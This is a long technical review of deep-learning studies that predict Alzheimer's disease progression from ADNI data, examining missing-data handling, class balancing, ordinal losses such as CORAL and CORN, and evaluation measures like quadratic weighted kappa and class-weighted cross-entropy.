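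The team kept all 23 variables, including the amyloid PET scan that 83% of visits lack. The 30% cut-off from the cardiac-arrest study would have left only the diagnosis and three other variables: a questionnaire about everyday activities, a dementia rating called the CDR-SB, and the Mini-Mental State Examination. These three have missing rates between 29.4% and 29.9%.

Those missing rates also depend on the order of the cleaning steps. The team deleted visits without a diagnosis, and most of the tests seem to be missing at those visits. If every recorded hippocampal volume came from a visit with a diagnosis, deleting the other visits would lower that variable's missing rate from 47% to 24%. A 30% cut-off would then remove the variable if applied before this step but keep it if applied afterwards. Spinal-fluid tau would still be missing from at least 73% of the remaining visits.

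### People who improved

The study leaves out everyone whose diagnosis ever improved. In his thesis, *Deep Learning Methods for Predicting Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, Moghaddami (2026) argues that such changes are probably diagnostic errors rather than real recoveries.

That may be right, but errors of this kind would also create false converters. A person diagnosed as normal, then mildly impaired, then normal again is excluded, while someone with the same first two diagnoses who then leaves the study counts as a converter. The exclusion also relies on data from later visits, which a doctor making a prediction wouldn't have.

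The 1,627 sequences come from 1,677 participants, so the team excluded at most 50 people for any reason. If the best model had been wrong about all 50, its accuracy would have been 80% instead of 82%. Other ADNI studies found that a slightly larger share of people who start with mild impairment return to normal. *Predicting Alzheimer's disease progression using deep recurrent neural networks* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2020) splits each person's visits into an earlier and a later half. Of the 741 people with mild impairment at the end of the first half, 37 had normal cognition at the end of the second. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) reports 77 people who returned to normal, about 9% of the mildly impaired participants whose outcome was known, and also excludes them.

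### Filling gaps with a recurrent network

Moghaddami's team filled the missing values with a method that Nguyen and colleagues had developed for the same data and called model filling. It uses a minimal recurrent network, a small neural network that processes a person's history month by month and carries forward a numerical summary of it. Each month, the network updates the summary:

new summary = f × old summary + (1 − f) × new input

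Here f is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates each month from the old summary and the new input. A weight near 1 keeps the old information and a weight near 0 replaces it. From the new summary, the network predicts all 23 variables for the following month. Its next input is the recorded value for that month if there is one, and its own prediction otherwise. When a value is missing at the start, the method uses the average of the training patients. Only recorded values count toward the training error.

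Nguyen and colleagues compared model filling with two simpler methods, carrying the last value forward and drawing a straight line between the values on either side of a gap. Model filling gave better predictions, especially of a memory and thinking score and of the volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, likely in part because it uses all the variables. For example, a falling memory score can lower its estimate of a missing hippocampal volume, whereas carrying the last volume forward ignores the memory score.

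For someone who has never had a spinal-fluid test, though, every tau value is estimated from the average and that person's other results, so it adds little to the other columns. Moghaddami's team describes no missing-value indicators, which means its models apparently couldn't distinguish a measured tau level from an estimated one.

The paper also doesn't say whether the network that filled in missing values was trained without the test patients. *PROMISE-AD* (Lyu, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) used the same source data and fitted its imputation on training patients only, which is safer.

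### Accuracy for stable patients and converters

Three of the five models are recurrent networks: the minimal one, the GRU and the LSTM. The other two are Transformers, which process all of a person's visits at once and learn how much weight to give each. One is the team's own and the other is an existing design for time series. The team used ten-fold cross-validation.

| Model | Natural data: stable | Natural data: converters | Balanced data: stable | Balanced data: converters |
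|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no change" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Minimal recurrent network | 98.6% | 12.9% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| GRU | 98.4% | 18.4% | 97.4% | 32.3% |
| LSTM | 97.3% | 21.7% | 92.6% | 43.9% |
| Time-series Transformer | 85.6% | 69.4% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 88.3% | 64.8% | 81.4% | 79.2% |

On the natural data, the minimal network's overall accuracy is 77.7%, less than three points above the 75% of the "no change" rule. The Transformer reaches 82.4%, only 4.7 points more than the minimal network, but it correctly identifies about five times as many converters.

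(Moghaddami's thesis gives the Transformer 69.4% for converters, the same as the time-series model. Only the paper's 64.8% is consistent with an overall accuracy of 82.4%.)

Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. The minimal network's recall, averaged over normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, is 76%. Most people with each diagnosis already had it at the previous visit, so repeating the old diagnosis gives decent recall for all three. Averaging corrects for some diagnoses being more common than others, but not for people whose diagnosis changes being outnumbered by people whose diagnosis stays the same.

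The authors conclude that attention, the mechanism Transformers use to weight visits, suits early detection better than recurrence. The gap is large enough that some real difference between the models is likely, but the two types also had different training targets. The recurrent networks learned to predict the diagnosis at every recorded visit after the first, while the Transformer seems to have learned only from the final one. If every sequence had five visits, a recurrent network would have four diagnoses to predict per person, and at most one would be a change. Even in the balanced data, only one in eight of its targets would be a change, compared with one in two for the Transformer. Training the recurrent networks on the final diagnosis alone would show how much of the gap comes from the targets.

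The significance tests are also too lenient because they treat the ten test groups as independent, although the models behind them share most of their training patients. Nguyen and colleagues used a corrected test for this reason. The correction would hardly matter for the converters, where the gap is more than 40 points, but it could matter for the Transformer's lead over the GRU in class-averaged score (p = 0.041).

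### What balancing changed

To balance the data, the team randomly discarded stable sequences until there were equal numbers of stable and converter sequences at each history length. This removed about 817 of the 1,222 stable sequences, or half of all the data. The Transformer's accuracy rose by 14 points for converters and fell by 7 for stable patients. The minimal network's accuracy rose by 16 points for converters and fell by 3 for stable patients, but it still missed 71% of converters.

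The team balanced the test patients as well as the training patients. The reported results confirm this, since each overall accuracy is the unweighted average of the stable and converter accuracies. The Transformer's 80.2%, for example, is about halfway between 81.4% and 79.2%. The overall accuracies for the natural and balanced datasets were therefore measured on different populations, so the drop from 82.4% to 80.2% is little evidence of the effect of balancing.

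The separate figures for converters and stable patients are easier to compare across the two datasets, though not strictly comparable. The converters should be the same 405 people in both, because the team discarded only stable sequences. The stable patients in the balanced dataset are a one-third sample with the same mix of history lengths as the converters. This affects the comparison because the Transformer's disadvantage on stable patients was largest for short histories.

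Applying the separate accuracies for converters and stable patients to the natural mix gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. Among 1,000 people, 249 of them converters, the Transformer trained on balanced data would classify 36 more converters correctly and 52 more stable patients incorrectly than the one trained on natural data. Its overall accuracy would fall from 82% to 81%. For all three recurrent networks, overall accuracy would rise by about two or three points, so training on the natural data had made them predict a change too rarely, even judged by overall accuracy alone.

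The trade-off looks worse in a clinic where 5% of patients convert by the next visit. Among 1,000 patients, the balanced Transformer would correctly identify about 7 more converters but misclassify about 66 more stable patients. It would be the better choice only if missing a converter were at least nine times as bad as misclassifying a stable patient. The paper argues that a missed converter is much worse than a false alarm because early treatment can slow the disease, but it doesn't quantify the difference.

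Discarding data may also have been unnecessary. The team could have trained on all 1,627 sequences and lowered the probability threshold for predicting a worse diagnosis. In the ovarian cancer data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues, moving the threshold detected as many cancers as resampling did. Moghaddami's team didn't try this or report calibration, which resampling often damages.

The AUC values don't show whether balancing made the models better at ranking patients. The Transformer's AUC fell from 0.920 on the natural data to 0.883 on the balanced data, but the balanced test set has a larger share of converters, who are harder to classify. For each recurrent network, the paper gives the same AUC and F1 score (a measure that combines recall and precision) on both datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. The GRU, for example, has an AUC of 0.846 and an F1 score of 0.786 on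 both. The minimal network classified only 62% of people correctly in the balanced data, which is hard to reconcile with its F1 score of 0.766. The paper's statement that the recurrent networks had the higher F1 scores on balanced data is therefore unreliable.

### Training without the sparse variables

Moghaddami's team also retrained the Transformer on the natural data, leaving out whole groups of variables. They scored it by BCA, on which a model that gives everyone the same label gets 0.5.

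| Variables used | BCA | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.874 | |
| Without cognitive tests | 0.736 | −15.8% |
| Without MRI volumes | 0.874 | +0.1% |
| Without PET and spinal-fluid biomarkers | 0.868 | −1.3% |
| Cognitive tests only | 0.868 | −0.7% |
| MRI volumes only | 0.792 | −9.3% |
| Biomarkers only | 0.821 | −6.1% |

The biomarkers are the sparsest variables, missing from 74% to 83% of visits, and leaving them out reportedly lowered the score by 1.3%, to 0.868. One of those two numbers must be wrong, since 0.868 is only 0.7% below 0.874. Either way, the result seems to support a missingness cut-off, because deleting every biomarker barely lowered the score.

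Part of the explanation is that doctors use the cognitive tests to decide whether someone has mild impairment or dementia, so the latest scores are close to a finer-grained version of the current diagnosis. For the three-quarters of people whose diagnosis doesn't change, the current diagnosis is the correct prediction. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced one variable at a time with its average in the test data. Replacing the diagnosis lowered the BCA from 0.887 to 0.770, and replacing the CDR-SB, which they note is used in making the diagnosis, lowered it to 0.858. Replacing any one of the five biomarkers left it between 0.883 and 0.887, although the other four could still compensate for it.

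Biomarkers should help most with converters, the patients whose diagnosis is about to change, but the removal experiments don't report accuracy for them separately. Converters are a quarter of the sequences, so if removing the biomarkers had lowered accuracy by five points on converters and not at all on stable patients, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.2 points. A five-point loss on converters would matter, but it could easily be missed in the published score.

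The experiments are also noisy. In another run, the team limited the model to the last four visits before the prediction, and the BCA fell by 5%, to 0.830. The limit affects only people with more than four earlier visits, about a quarter of the sample. Either the model became much worse for those people, or retraining alone can move the score by several per cent. If retraining caused the drop, a change of 1.3% is too small to interpret.

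The results for the groups are also inconsistent. Without the cognitive tests, the model still had the MRI volumes and the biomarkers, yet it scored 0.736, lower than with either group alone. It also scored lower than the minimal recurrent network (0.819), which mostly repeats the last diagnosis. The paper doesn't say whether these runs kept the last diagnosis as an input.

Imputation may explain why the biomarkers did so well on their own. If the team filled the gaps once, before removing any variables, the recurrent network estimated most of the biomarker values from the cognitive tests and the diagnosis. The "biomarkers only" model would then have received information about cognition through the imputed values. Removing the biomarkers would also have had little effect on performance, because most of their information came from the other columns. It would be cleaner to remove the variables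 first, impute again and then compare the models.

Moghaddami's thesis has a second set of results, labelled as coming from the balanced data. Leaving out the biomarkers lowered the score by 0.8%, and leaving out the MRI volumes lowered it by 3.2%. Leaving out the cognitive tests lowered it by 15.76%, the same to two decimal places as on the natural data, so one of the two figures may be another copying error.

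### Evidence from converters alone

Kamalov's study comes closer to measuring what the sparse tests contribute for people who might convert. It includes only people with mild impairment and predicts who will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Of the 307 people with complete data, 91 converted. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly inputs (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal-fluid markers and the APOE gene test) and compared the predictions with those from the complete data. Age, sex, education and cognitive scores were always available.

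Hiding some inputs again lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.91–0.92 with complete data to an average of 0.88–0.90, depending on how the model handled the gaps. But predictions for individual patients often changed a lot. Restoring a hidden amyloid scan moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, and restoring the spinal-fluid markers did so in 22% to 29%. These shifts show that the model relies on the tests, though some may have been in the wrong direction. A 10-point change barely shows in an average over all patients, but it could affect whether a doctor orders treatment or another scan.

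Kamalov also found that a model can appear to use a test that the patient never had. Between 12% and 23% of the credit in the model's explanations went to inputs that had been hidden and replaced with substitutes, and the share was lowest when an indicator marked missing values. Measures of variable importance also need caution when most of a variable's values are imputed, as they are for the biomarkers in Moghaddami's data.

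Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, used only variables with at most 10% of values missing, which excluded the sparse biomarkers, and removed visits with more than 10% missing. Their model starts from people with the same diagnosis and predicts when it will worsen, so it can't score well by repeating the last diagnosis. They also removed diagnosis fields from the inputs. For progression from mild impairment to dementia, the model had a C-index of 0.894, the best of 13 methods. This shows how well the common measurements can rank patients by risk, but not how much the sparse biomarkers would have added, because the team fitted no version that included them.

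The biomarkers might be most useful at the earlier step, from normal cognition to mild impairment, because amyloid and tau build up before memory declines. However, ADNI includes few people who convert at this step. Lyu and colleagues had 358 eligible people who started with normal cognition, and the test group of 53 included 12 converters, only six of whom converted within five years. Lyu and colleagues describe their results at fixed time points for this group as exploratory. Moghaddami's 70 early converters come to about seven per test group, so a separate accuracy for them would have been imprecise.

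## An ordinal loss for normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia

Balancing the training data changes how often people whose diagnosis worsens appear in training. Researchers can also change the penalty for each kind of mistake. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong diagnoses.

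Two forecasts for a patient with dementia might both give dementia a probability of 30%. The first gives 10% to normal cognition and 60% to mild impairment, and the second reverses these two probabilities. The second is much further from the truth, but the cross-entropy is 1.20 for both. An ordinal loss uses the order of the diagnoses, so it penalises the second forecast more.

### One score and two cut-points

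CORAL (consistent rank logits) is a common ordinal loss, which Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019) introduced in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*. It replaces a single three-way classification with two yes/no questions. If the diagnoses are numbered 0 for normal cognition, 1 for mild impairment and 2 for dementia, the questions are whether the patient's diagnosis is above 0 and whether it is above 1.

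The network turns the patient's record into a single score g, which should be higher for more severe disease. It then adds a different constant for each question:

P(y > 0) = sigmoid(g + b₀)

P(y > 1) = sigmoid(g + b₁)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. The constants b₀ and b₁ act as cut-points on the scale of scores, and the network learns them along with everything else. Subtraction gives the probability of each diagnosis:

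- normal cognition: 1 − P(y > 0)
- mild impairment: P(y > 0) − P(y > 1)
- dementia: P(y > 1)

The loss is the average of the two yes/no cross-entropies. In the first forecast for the patient with dementia, P(y > 0) is 90% and P(y > 1) is 30%, so the loss is (0.11 + 1.20)/2 = 0.65. In the second, P(y > 0) is only 40%, so the loss rises to 1.06.

The probability of mild impairment would be negative if b₁ were larger than b₀. Cao and colleagues proved that this can't happen once training has minimised the loss.

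*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) applied CORAL to ADNI and started training with cut-points of 0.5 and −0.5. For a patient with a score of 0, these cut-points give P(y > 0) = 62.2% and P(y > 1) = 37.8%, so the class probabilities are 37.8% for normal cognition, 24.5% for mild impairment and 37.8% for dementia. With these cut-points, 24.5% is the highest probability mild impairment can get at any score.

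If the model picks the most probable diagnosis, it therefore can't label anyone as mildly impaired until training has moved the cut-points more than 1.39 (2 ln 2) apart. Cao and colleagues use another rule, which starts at the lowest stage and moves up one stage for each of the two probabilities that exceeds 50%. Under that rule, the model labels every patient with a score between −0.5 and 0.5 as mildly impaired from the start, even though mild impairment is never their most probable diagnosis. Hariharan and colleagues don't specify which rule they used.

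The limit should matter only early in training. In Hong and colleagues' baseline counts, 71% of ADNI participants were at least mildly impaired and 18% had dementia. Even with an uninformative score, the best cut-points for that mix would be 0.92 and −1.54, a gap of 2.46. If class weights made the three diagnoses count equally, however, the best gap for such a score would be exactly 1.39, and the model would give all three diagnoses the same probability.

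### CORN and other ordinal losses

The gap between the cut-points is the same for every patient, so with a gap of 1, the odds of being at least mildly impaired are always 2.7 times the odds of dementia. A CORAL model must also use the same score at both boundaries, although the measurements that separate normal cognition from mild impairment may differ from those that separate mild impairment from dementia.

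Shi, Cao and Raschka (2021) removed this restriction in *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities*. Their method, CORN, gives each question its own weights in the output layer. It trains the first question on everyone and the second only on people who are at least mildly impaired. Suppose the model gives a patient an 80% chance of being impaired and, if impaired, a 30% chance of having dementia. The probability of dementia is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, which leaves 56% for mild impairment and 20% for normal cognition. The probability of dementia can't exceed the probability of impairment because it is the probability of impairment multiplied by a number no greater than 1.

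However, the second question has less training data. It would have 1,008 people instead of 1,410 in Hong and colleagues' baseline counts. Shi and colleagues report that CORN substantially outperformed CORAL, but their main tests used face photographs labelled by age, images scored for beauty and a general-purpose tabular dataset.

Other researchers add an ordinal term to cross-entropy instead of replacing it. *APLG-Net*, a model that classifies MRI scans, has a second output for CORAL's two questions. Each question has its own weights, so the two answers can be inconsistent. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer's Disease Staging Using MRI* penalises the squared difference between the average predicted stage and the true one. Used alone, that penalty would be zero for a mildly impaired patient if the model gave them a 50% chance of normal cognition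 and a 50% chance of dementia, because the average stage would be 1, the same as the true stage. The cross-entropy term is needed to penalise such forecasts.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Studies of ordinal losses often report the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts an error of two stages four times as heavily as an error of one:

QWK = 1 − (weighted errors made ÷ weighted errors expected by chance)

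The expected errors are those that would occur if the predicted labels were randomly shuffled among the patients. A QWK of 1 means every prediction is correct, and a model that gives everyone the same label scores 0.

A model can still score well on QWK while missing every change in diagnosis. One analysis by Hariharan and colleagues covers 874 records, grouped by current diagnosis: 333 normal, 420 mildly impaired and 121 with dementia. Suppose that 15% of the mildly impaired people (63) have dementia at the next visit, 3% of the normal group (10) have become mildly impaired, and nobody improves. A rule that repeats the last diagnosis makes 73 one-stage errors, compared with 894 weighted errors expected by chance. Its QWK is 1 − 73/894 = 0.92, and its balanced accuracy is 88%.

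### What happened on ADNI

Hariharan and colleagues split 2,039 ADNI participants with at least three visits into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. A person with five visits provides four examples, and in each the model predicts the next diagnosis from all the visits up to that point. The 28 inputs include the current diagnosis, brain measurements, memory tests and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), an interview used to stage dementia.

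The team filled gaps by copying values from the same person's earlier and later visits. When a value comes from a later visit, a model may use a measurement taken on or after the day of the diagnosis it is predicting. This could make all the models look better than they are.

The team's model is a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines recurrent layers with attention. Its training uses CORAL, penalizes errors on dementia more heavily, and repeats examples in which the diagnosis changes (oversampling). The other models are a small network that uses only the latest visit, an LSTM, and two Transformers, one of which also uses the time between visits. The team trained every model with five random seeds, and the table gives the average results.

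| Model | Loss | QWK | Balanced accuracy | AUC, all diagnoses | AUC, mild impairment against dementia | Two-stage errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | cross-entropy | 0.886 | 87.1% | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.0% |
| Latest visit only | CORAL | 0.877 | 86.1% | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.0% |
| LSTM | cross-entropy | 0.894 | 87.8% | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.0% |
| LSTM | CORAL | 0.879 | 86.4% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.1% |
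| Transformer | cross-entropy | 0.886 | 87.0% | 0.949 | 0.937 | 0.0% |
| Transformer | CORAL | 0.873 | 85.5% | 0.930 | 0.921 | 0.0% |
| Transformer with visit times | CORAL | 0.882 | 86.5% | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | CORAL | 0.897 | 88.3% | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.0% |

In the paper's results, CORAL lowered QWK for all three architectures trained both with and without it, by 0.009, 0.015 and 0.013, and also lowered balanced accuracy. The paper's text instead says that CORAL improved QWK for all three, most of all for the latest-visit model. That model had the smallest drop in QWK and was the only one whose AUC improved.

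The text also credits CORAL with reducing two-stage errors to nearly zero, but the cross-entropy models made almost none either. This is unsurprising because the current diagnosis is an input and people rarely go from normal cognition to dementia between two visits. An ordinal loss is mainly meant to prevent such errors, so it could improve little here. CORAL keeps the two probabilities in the right order, but a model trained with it can still label a person with dementia as normal if that person's score is low enough.

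These results don't show that CORAL made the models worse. Hariharan and colleagues describe the heavier dementia penalties and the oversampling only for the CORAL models. If the cross-entropy models had neither, each pair differs in rebalancing as well as in the loss. Oversampling alone could lower QWK on a test set with the natural mix, because it teaches a model to predict change too often. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the rebalancing, the team would have had to train each network with both losses, each with and without the rebalancing.

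The Temporal Fusion Transformer has no cross-entropy version, so its lead over the ordinary models could come from the architecture, the loss or the rebalancing. Comparing it with the other CORAL models isolates the architecture better, because all of them used the same weights and oversampling. It led those models by 0.015 to 0.024 in QWK. Its lead over the ordinary LSTM was only 0.003, less than the variation between random seeds. That variation doesn't include the effect of testing on different patients, because every seed used the same test group of about 300 people.

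The table also omits the rule that repeats each patient's last diagnosis. In the worked example, this rule has a QWK of 0.92, higher than that of any model here, and its balanced accuracy matches the best model's. The example assumes that nobody improves and that 15% of patients with mild impairment progress each year, the top of the usual 10–15% range. A few recoveries would lower the QWK slightly. Without the rule's real score, it is unclear whether any of the eight models predicts the next diagnosis better than the rule does, though their AUCs suggest that they rank patients by risk well.

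### Risks that are too high and dementia that comes too soon

Hariharan and colleagues then froze the trained network and added a second model that generates possible futures for each patient in ten six-month steps. The second model's calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.095 for normal cognition, 0.040 for mild impairment and 0.034 for dementia. Among people with a predicted 20–30% chance of staying normal, the share who did was much higher.

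The paper attributes this to class imbalance and oversampling. Oversampling tends to inflate the predicted risk of the classes it repeats, as resampling did for ovarian cancer. But the paper describes oversampling for the first network and not for the generator, so any effect on the generator would be indirect. The CORAL output can't explain the error, because the generator uses a separate output for the diagnosis. The paper gives no calibration results for the CORAL probabilities. It suggests recalibrating each class afterwards, which would not require retraining.

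The generator also predicts dementia too soon. Among mildly impaired people in the test set, the median time to dementia in the generated futures was 2.0 years, while the authors cite 3 to 5 years for ADNI. They think the main cause is that late visits are over-represented in training. A person with eleven visits provides ten examples and a person with three provides two, so people who stay in the study longer contribute more examples. Some of them have recently developed dementia, and the authors argue that this gives the model too many cases of imminent or recent conversion. They propose giving early, middle and late visits more equal weight.

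This explanation is doubtful. An example that begins after someone has developed dementia gives no direct information about how fast mild impairment progresses. A person with mild impairment who attends eleven visits without converting provides ten examples of no change, which should make the predicted conversion to dementia slower. In Hong and colleagues' counts, people with dementia also dropped out of the late visits faster than anyone else.

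The length of the time steps could explain more. The generator treats every step as six months, but the paper says that ADNI visits are six to twelve months apart and doesn't describe putting them on an even schedule. If the generator learned from yearly visits and treated each year's change as six months' worth, the futures it generates would progress up to twice as fast as they should. The generator also never allows a diagnosis to improve, so a random step into dementia is permanent.

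The 2.0 years may be correct, depending on how the team calculated it. The generated futures last five years, and the paper doesn't say whether the median leaves out those that never reach dementia. If 12% of mildly impaired people develop dementia each year, 47% develop it within five years, and half of that group develop it within 2.1 years. An accurate generator could therefore produce a median of about two years.

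### Missing tests on OASIS-3

Hariharan and colleagues tested their model, without retraining it, on 300 randomly chosen participants from OASIS-3, a collection of brain scans and clinical records from Washington University. QWK fell from 0.897 to 0.731 and balanced accuracy from 88% to 75%. The AUC for distinguishing mild impairment from dementia fell from 0.961 to 0.803.

The model had six inputs from memory and thinking tests: two versions of ADAS-Cog and four parts of the Mini-Mental State Examination. OASIS-3 had none of these inputs, because it doesn't use ADAS-Cog and records only the total Mini-Mental score. The team gave all 300 people the ADNI training average for each input, so a person with severe memory loss and a healthy volunteer had identical values for all six. The CDR ratings and the current diagnosis were still available, which probably limited the damage.

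This is an extreme missingness shift, because inputs that were usually recorded in training were never recorded in use. The two groups also differed, most of all in hippocampal volume and total CDR score, and the team describes OASIS-3 participants as older and more likely to have established dementia. The team attributes the fall partly to the missing tests and partly to these differences, but can't separate their effects. Replacing the same six inputs with their averages in the ADNI test set would show how much of the fall the missing tests can explain. The team could also have trained a version of the model that used the total Mini-Mental score, which both studies have.

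A model that uses only what both cohorts have can avoid the problem. *AdaptAD* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) classifies people as normal, mildly impaired or demented from one MRI scan, adding automated brain measurements when they are available. Of the 597 ADNI participants, 29% lacked those measurements, and the network learned a special "missing" input for them. Its AUC was 0.745 on ADNI and 0.780 on OASIS-3, and hiding the measurements changed the OASIS-3 result by less than 0.003. The 0.780 is still well below the 0.881 that Hariharan and colleagues' model fell to on OASIS-3, but that model is given each person's current diagnosis and CDR ratings. Lepcha and colleagues attribute their model's robustness mainly to how well it interprets the scan, and less to the special input.

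Hariharan and colleagues also tested whether they could identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. They trained five copies of their model and measured how much the copies' predictions about each person's future differed. The 30% of OASIS-3 records with the most disagreement contained 61% of the errors, so errors were about 3.6 times as likely there as in the rest. A clinic could send those cases to a specialist. However, this measure may miss some of the uncertainty caused by missing tests, because scores that are the same for everyone can't show whether the copies would use them differently.

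### Other head-to-head tests

Three other studies from 2026 compared ordinal and ordinary losses. *Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity Using Structural MRI* (Rauchmann, Laib and colleagues, 2026) predicted CDR stages 0 (no impairment), 0.5 (very mild) and 1 (mild dementia) from an MRI scan, age, sex, education and APOE genotype. The data came from ADNI and two other studies.

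Alhazmi (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Classification of Dataset-Derived Ordinal p53-Signature Size Categories*, sorted patches of abnormally stained cells into small, medium and large. Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, graded diabetic eye disease in five stages, using 3,662 retinal photographs. Their loss, ordinal cross-entropy, adds a penalty for probability placed on wrong grades, and the penalty grows with the distance from the true grade.

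| Study | Model | QWK, cross-entropy | QWK, ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | Latest visit; LSTM; Transformer | 0.886; 0.894; 0.886 | 0.877; 0.879; 0.873 (CORAL, with rebalancing) |
| Rauchmann and colleagues | MRI and patient data combined | 0.477 | 0.549 (CORN) |
| Alhazmi | Frozen image network | 0.722 | 0.768 (CORAL); 0.740 (CORN) |
| Dvora and colleagues | DenseNet121; InceptionV3; VGG19 | 0.798; 0.795; 0.770 | 0.803; 0.791; 0.774 (ordinal cross-entropy) |

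Alhazmi's comparison is the cleanest because all three losses used the same image features and patient splits, but it is small, with 113 images from 67 patients. The 95% interval for CORAL's gain of 0.046 runs from −0.004 to 0.114, so the gain could be chance. CORAL's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.195. Dividing both of CORAL's sigmoid inputs by one fitted number lowered the error to 0.157. The same correction would be easy to try on the ADNI models.

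Rauchmann and colleagues reported the largest gain, but recall for mild dementia fell from 67% to 50%. If mild dementia was as common in the 776 test cases as in the whole dataset, the ordinal model missed about 15 more of the roughly 90 cases. Recall for the other two stages rose by two or three percentage points, but balanced accuracy fell from 64% to 61%. The ordinal model still made two-stage errors in 3.0% of cases. A team that wanted to find people with dementia might prefer the ordinary model, although only 35% of the people it labelled as having mild dementia had it, compared with 45% for the ordinal model.

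The paper also gives two incompatible sets of results for its ordinary model. In one table the average error is 0.340 stages. Together with the share of two-stage errors, this implies an accuracy of about 70%, better than the ordinal model's 67%. In another table the average error is 0.475 stages and the accuracy is 58%. The ordinary model's QWK is nearly the same in both (0.477 and 0.474), so the ordinal model's gain on that measure may be real, but we can't tell which model was more accurate.

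In the retina study, none of the six order-aware losses was best on all three networks, and plain cross-entropy was never far behind. Dvora and colleagues averaged the results over five validation folds but report no margins of error, and their loss differs from cross-entropy by at most 0.005 in QWK. One of the other losses, which spreads part of the training target onto neighbouring grades, had the highest QWK on DenseNet121 (0.824), but its AUC was 0.823, compared with 0.896 for cross-entropy. Dvora and colleagues also state in their summary that the new loss improves calibration, but they report no measure of it.

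In the four studies, an ordinal loss helped most clearly where the model trained without one was weakest, and it didn't help where the current diagnosis was an input. This fits how an ordinal loss works, since it penalizes confusing distant stages more heavily and weaker models make that error more often. Four studies of different diseases, with different ordinal losses, aren't enough to establish the pattern.

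### The middle class and the cost of each error

Most errors in Alzheimer's staging involve neighbouring stages. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) attributes most of its remaining errors to the boundary between normal cognition and mild impairment, and suggests an ordinal loss as a next step. But an ordinal loss penalises those errors least, so it can make a model less likely to confuse normal cognition with dementia without helping it recognise mild impairment. In Rauchmann and colleagues' study, recall for the middle stage rose only from 49% to 52%. Alhazmi's main analysis chose the best of 26 methods, many of them ordinal, separately for each split of the data. Recall was 87% for small patches, 78% for large ones and 26% for medium ones.

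An ordinal loss is more useful when errors in one direction are worse. Dvora and colleagues also tested a version that penalized underestimating the disease twice as heavily as overestimating it. Their loss produced a lower average penalty than cross-entropy on all three networks, by 7%, 2% and 1%.

That comparison is unfair to cross-entropy because the team applied the unequal costs to the cross-entropy models only when scoring them. A doctor can also account for costs after training by choosing the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of normal cognition, 30% of mild impairment and 20% of dementia. Each stage of overestimation costs 1 and each stage of underestimation costs 2. Labelling the patient normal has an expected cost of 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4. Labelling the patient mildly impaired costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, and dementia costs 0.5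 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. The best label is mild impairment, although normal cognition is the most probable diagnosis.

This uses both the order of the diagnoses and the direction of the error without changing the training loss, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities.

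## Class weights and balanced ensembles for several diagnoses

Class weights build the cost of each error into the training loss, instead of leaving it to the doctor to apply afterwards. In weighted cross-entropy, the loss for one patient is

−w × log(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the patient's recorded diagnosis and w is the weight of that diagnosis. The usual choice, inverse-frequency weighting, is

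w = N ÷ (C × n)

where N is the number of patients, C the number of diagnoses and n the number of patients with this diagnosis. Each diagnosis then has the same total weight, however few patients have it. In Hong and colleagues' baseline counts from ADNI (402 normal, 760 mildly impaired, 248 with dementia), the weights are 1.17, 0.62 and 1.90, so an error on a person with dementia counts about three times as much as an error on a person with mild impairment.

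### What weights do to the probabilities

Suppose that, among patients with identical findings, a share q of each diagnosis is the true probability. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model's output equals q. Weighting makes the group look as if it contained w × q of each diagnosis, so the ideal output becomes

p = (w × q) ÷ (sum of w × q over all diagnoses)

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) prove this result for any number of classes. Take a patient whose true probabilities are 20% for normal cognition, 50% for mild impairment and 30% for dementia. With the ADNI weights, the ideal model outputs 21%, 28% and 51%, so the label changes from mild impairment to dementia. The weighted model ranks dementia above mild impairment whenever dementia is at least a third as likely. This raises recall for dementia, but the model gives such patients a 51% probability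 of dementia when only 30% of them have it.

A team can undo the distortion by applying the correction of Saerens and colleagues in reverse. Dividing each output by its weight and rescaling gives 20%, 50% and 30% again.

*A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models* (Lazic, 2025) includes a simulated example that follows the formula closely. Of 100 samples, 13 were positive, so inverse-frequency weights should multiply the odds of a positive by 87/13 = 6.7, which adds 1.90 to the log-odds. The weighted model's log-odds were about 2.00 too high, while the unweighted model's were off by 0.07. Weighting raised recall from 15% to 69%, lowered specificity from 99% to 68%, and doubled the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18. The AUC was 0.83 for both models.

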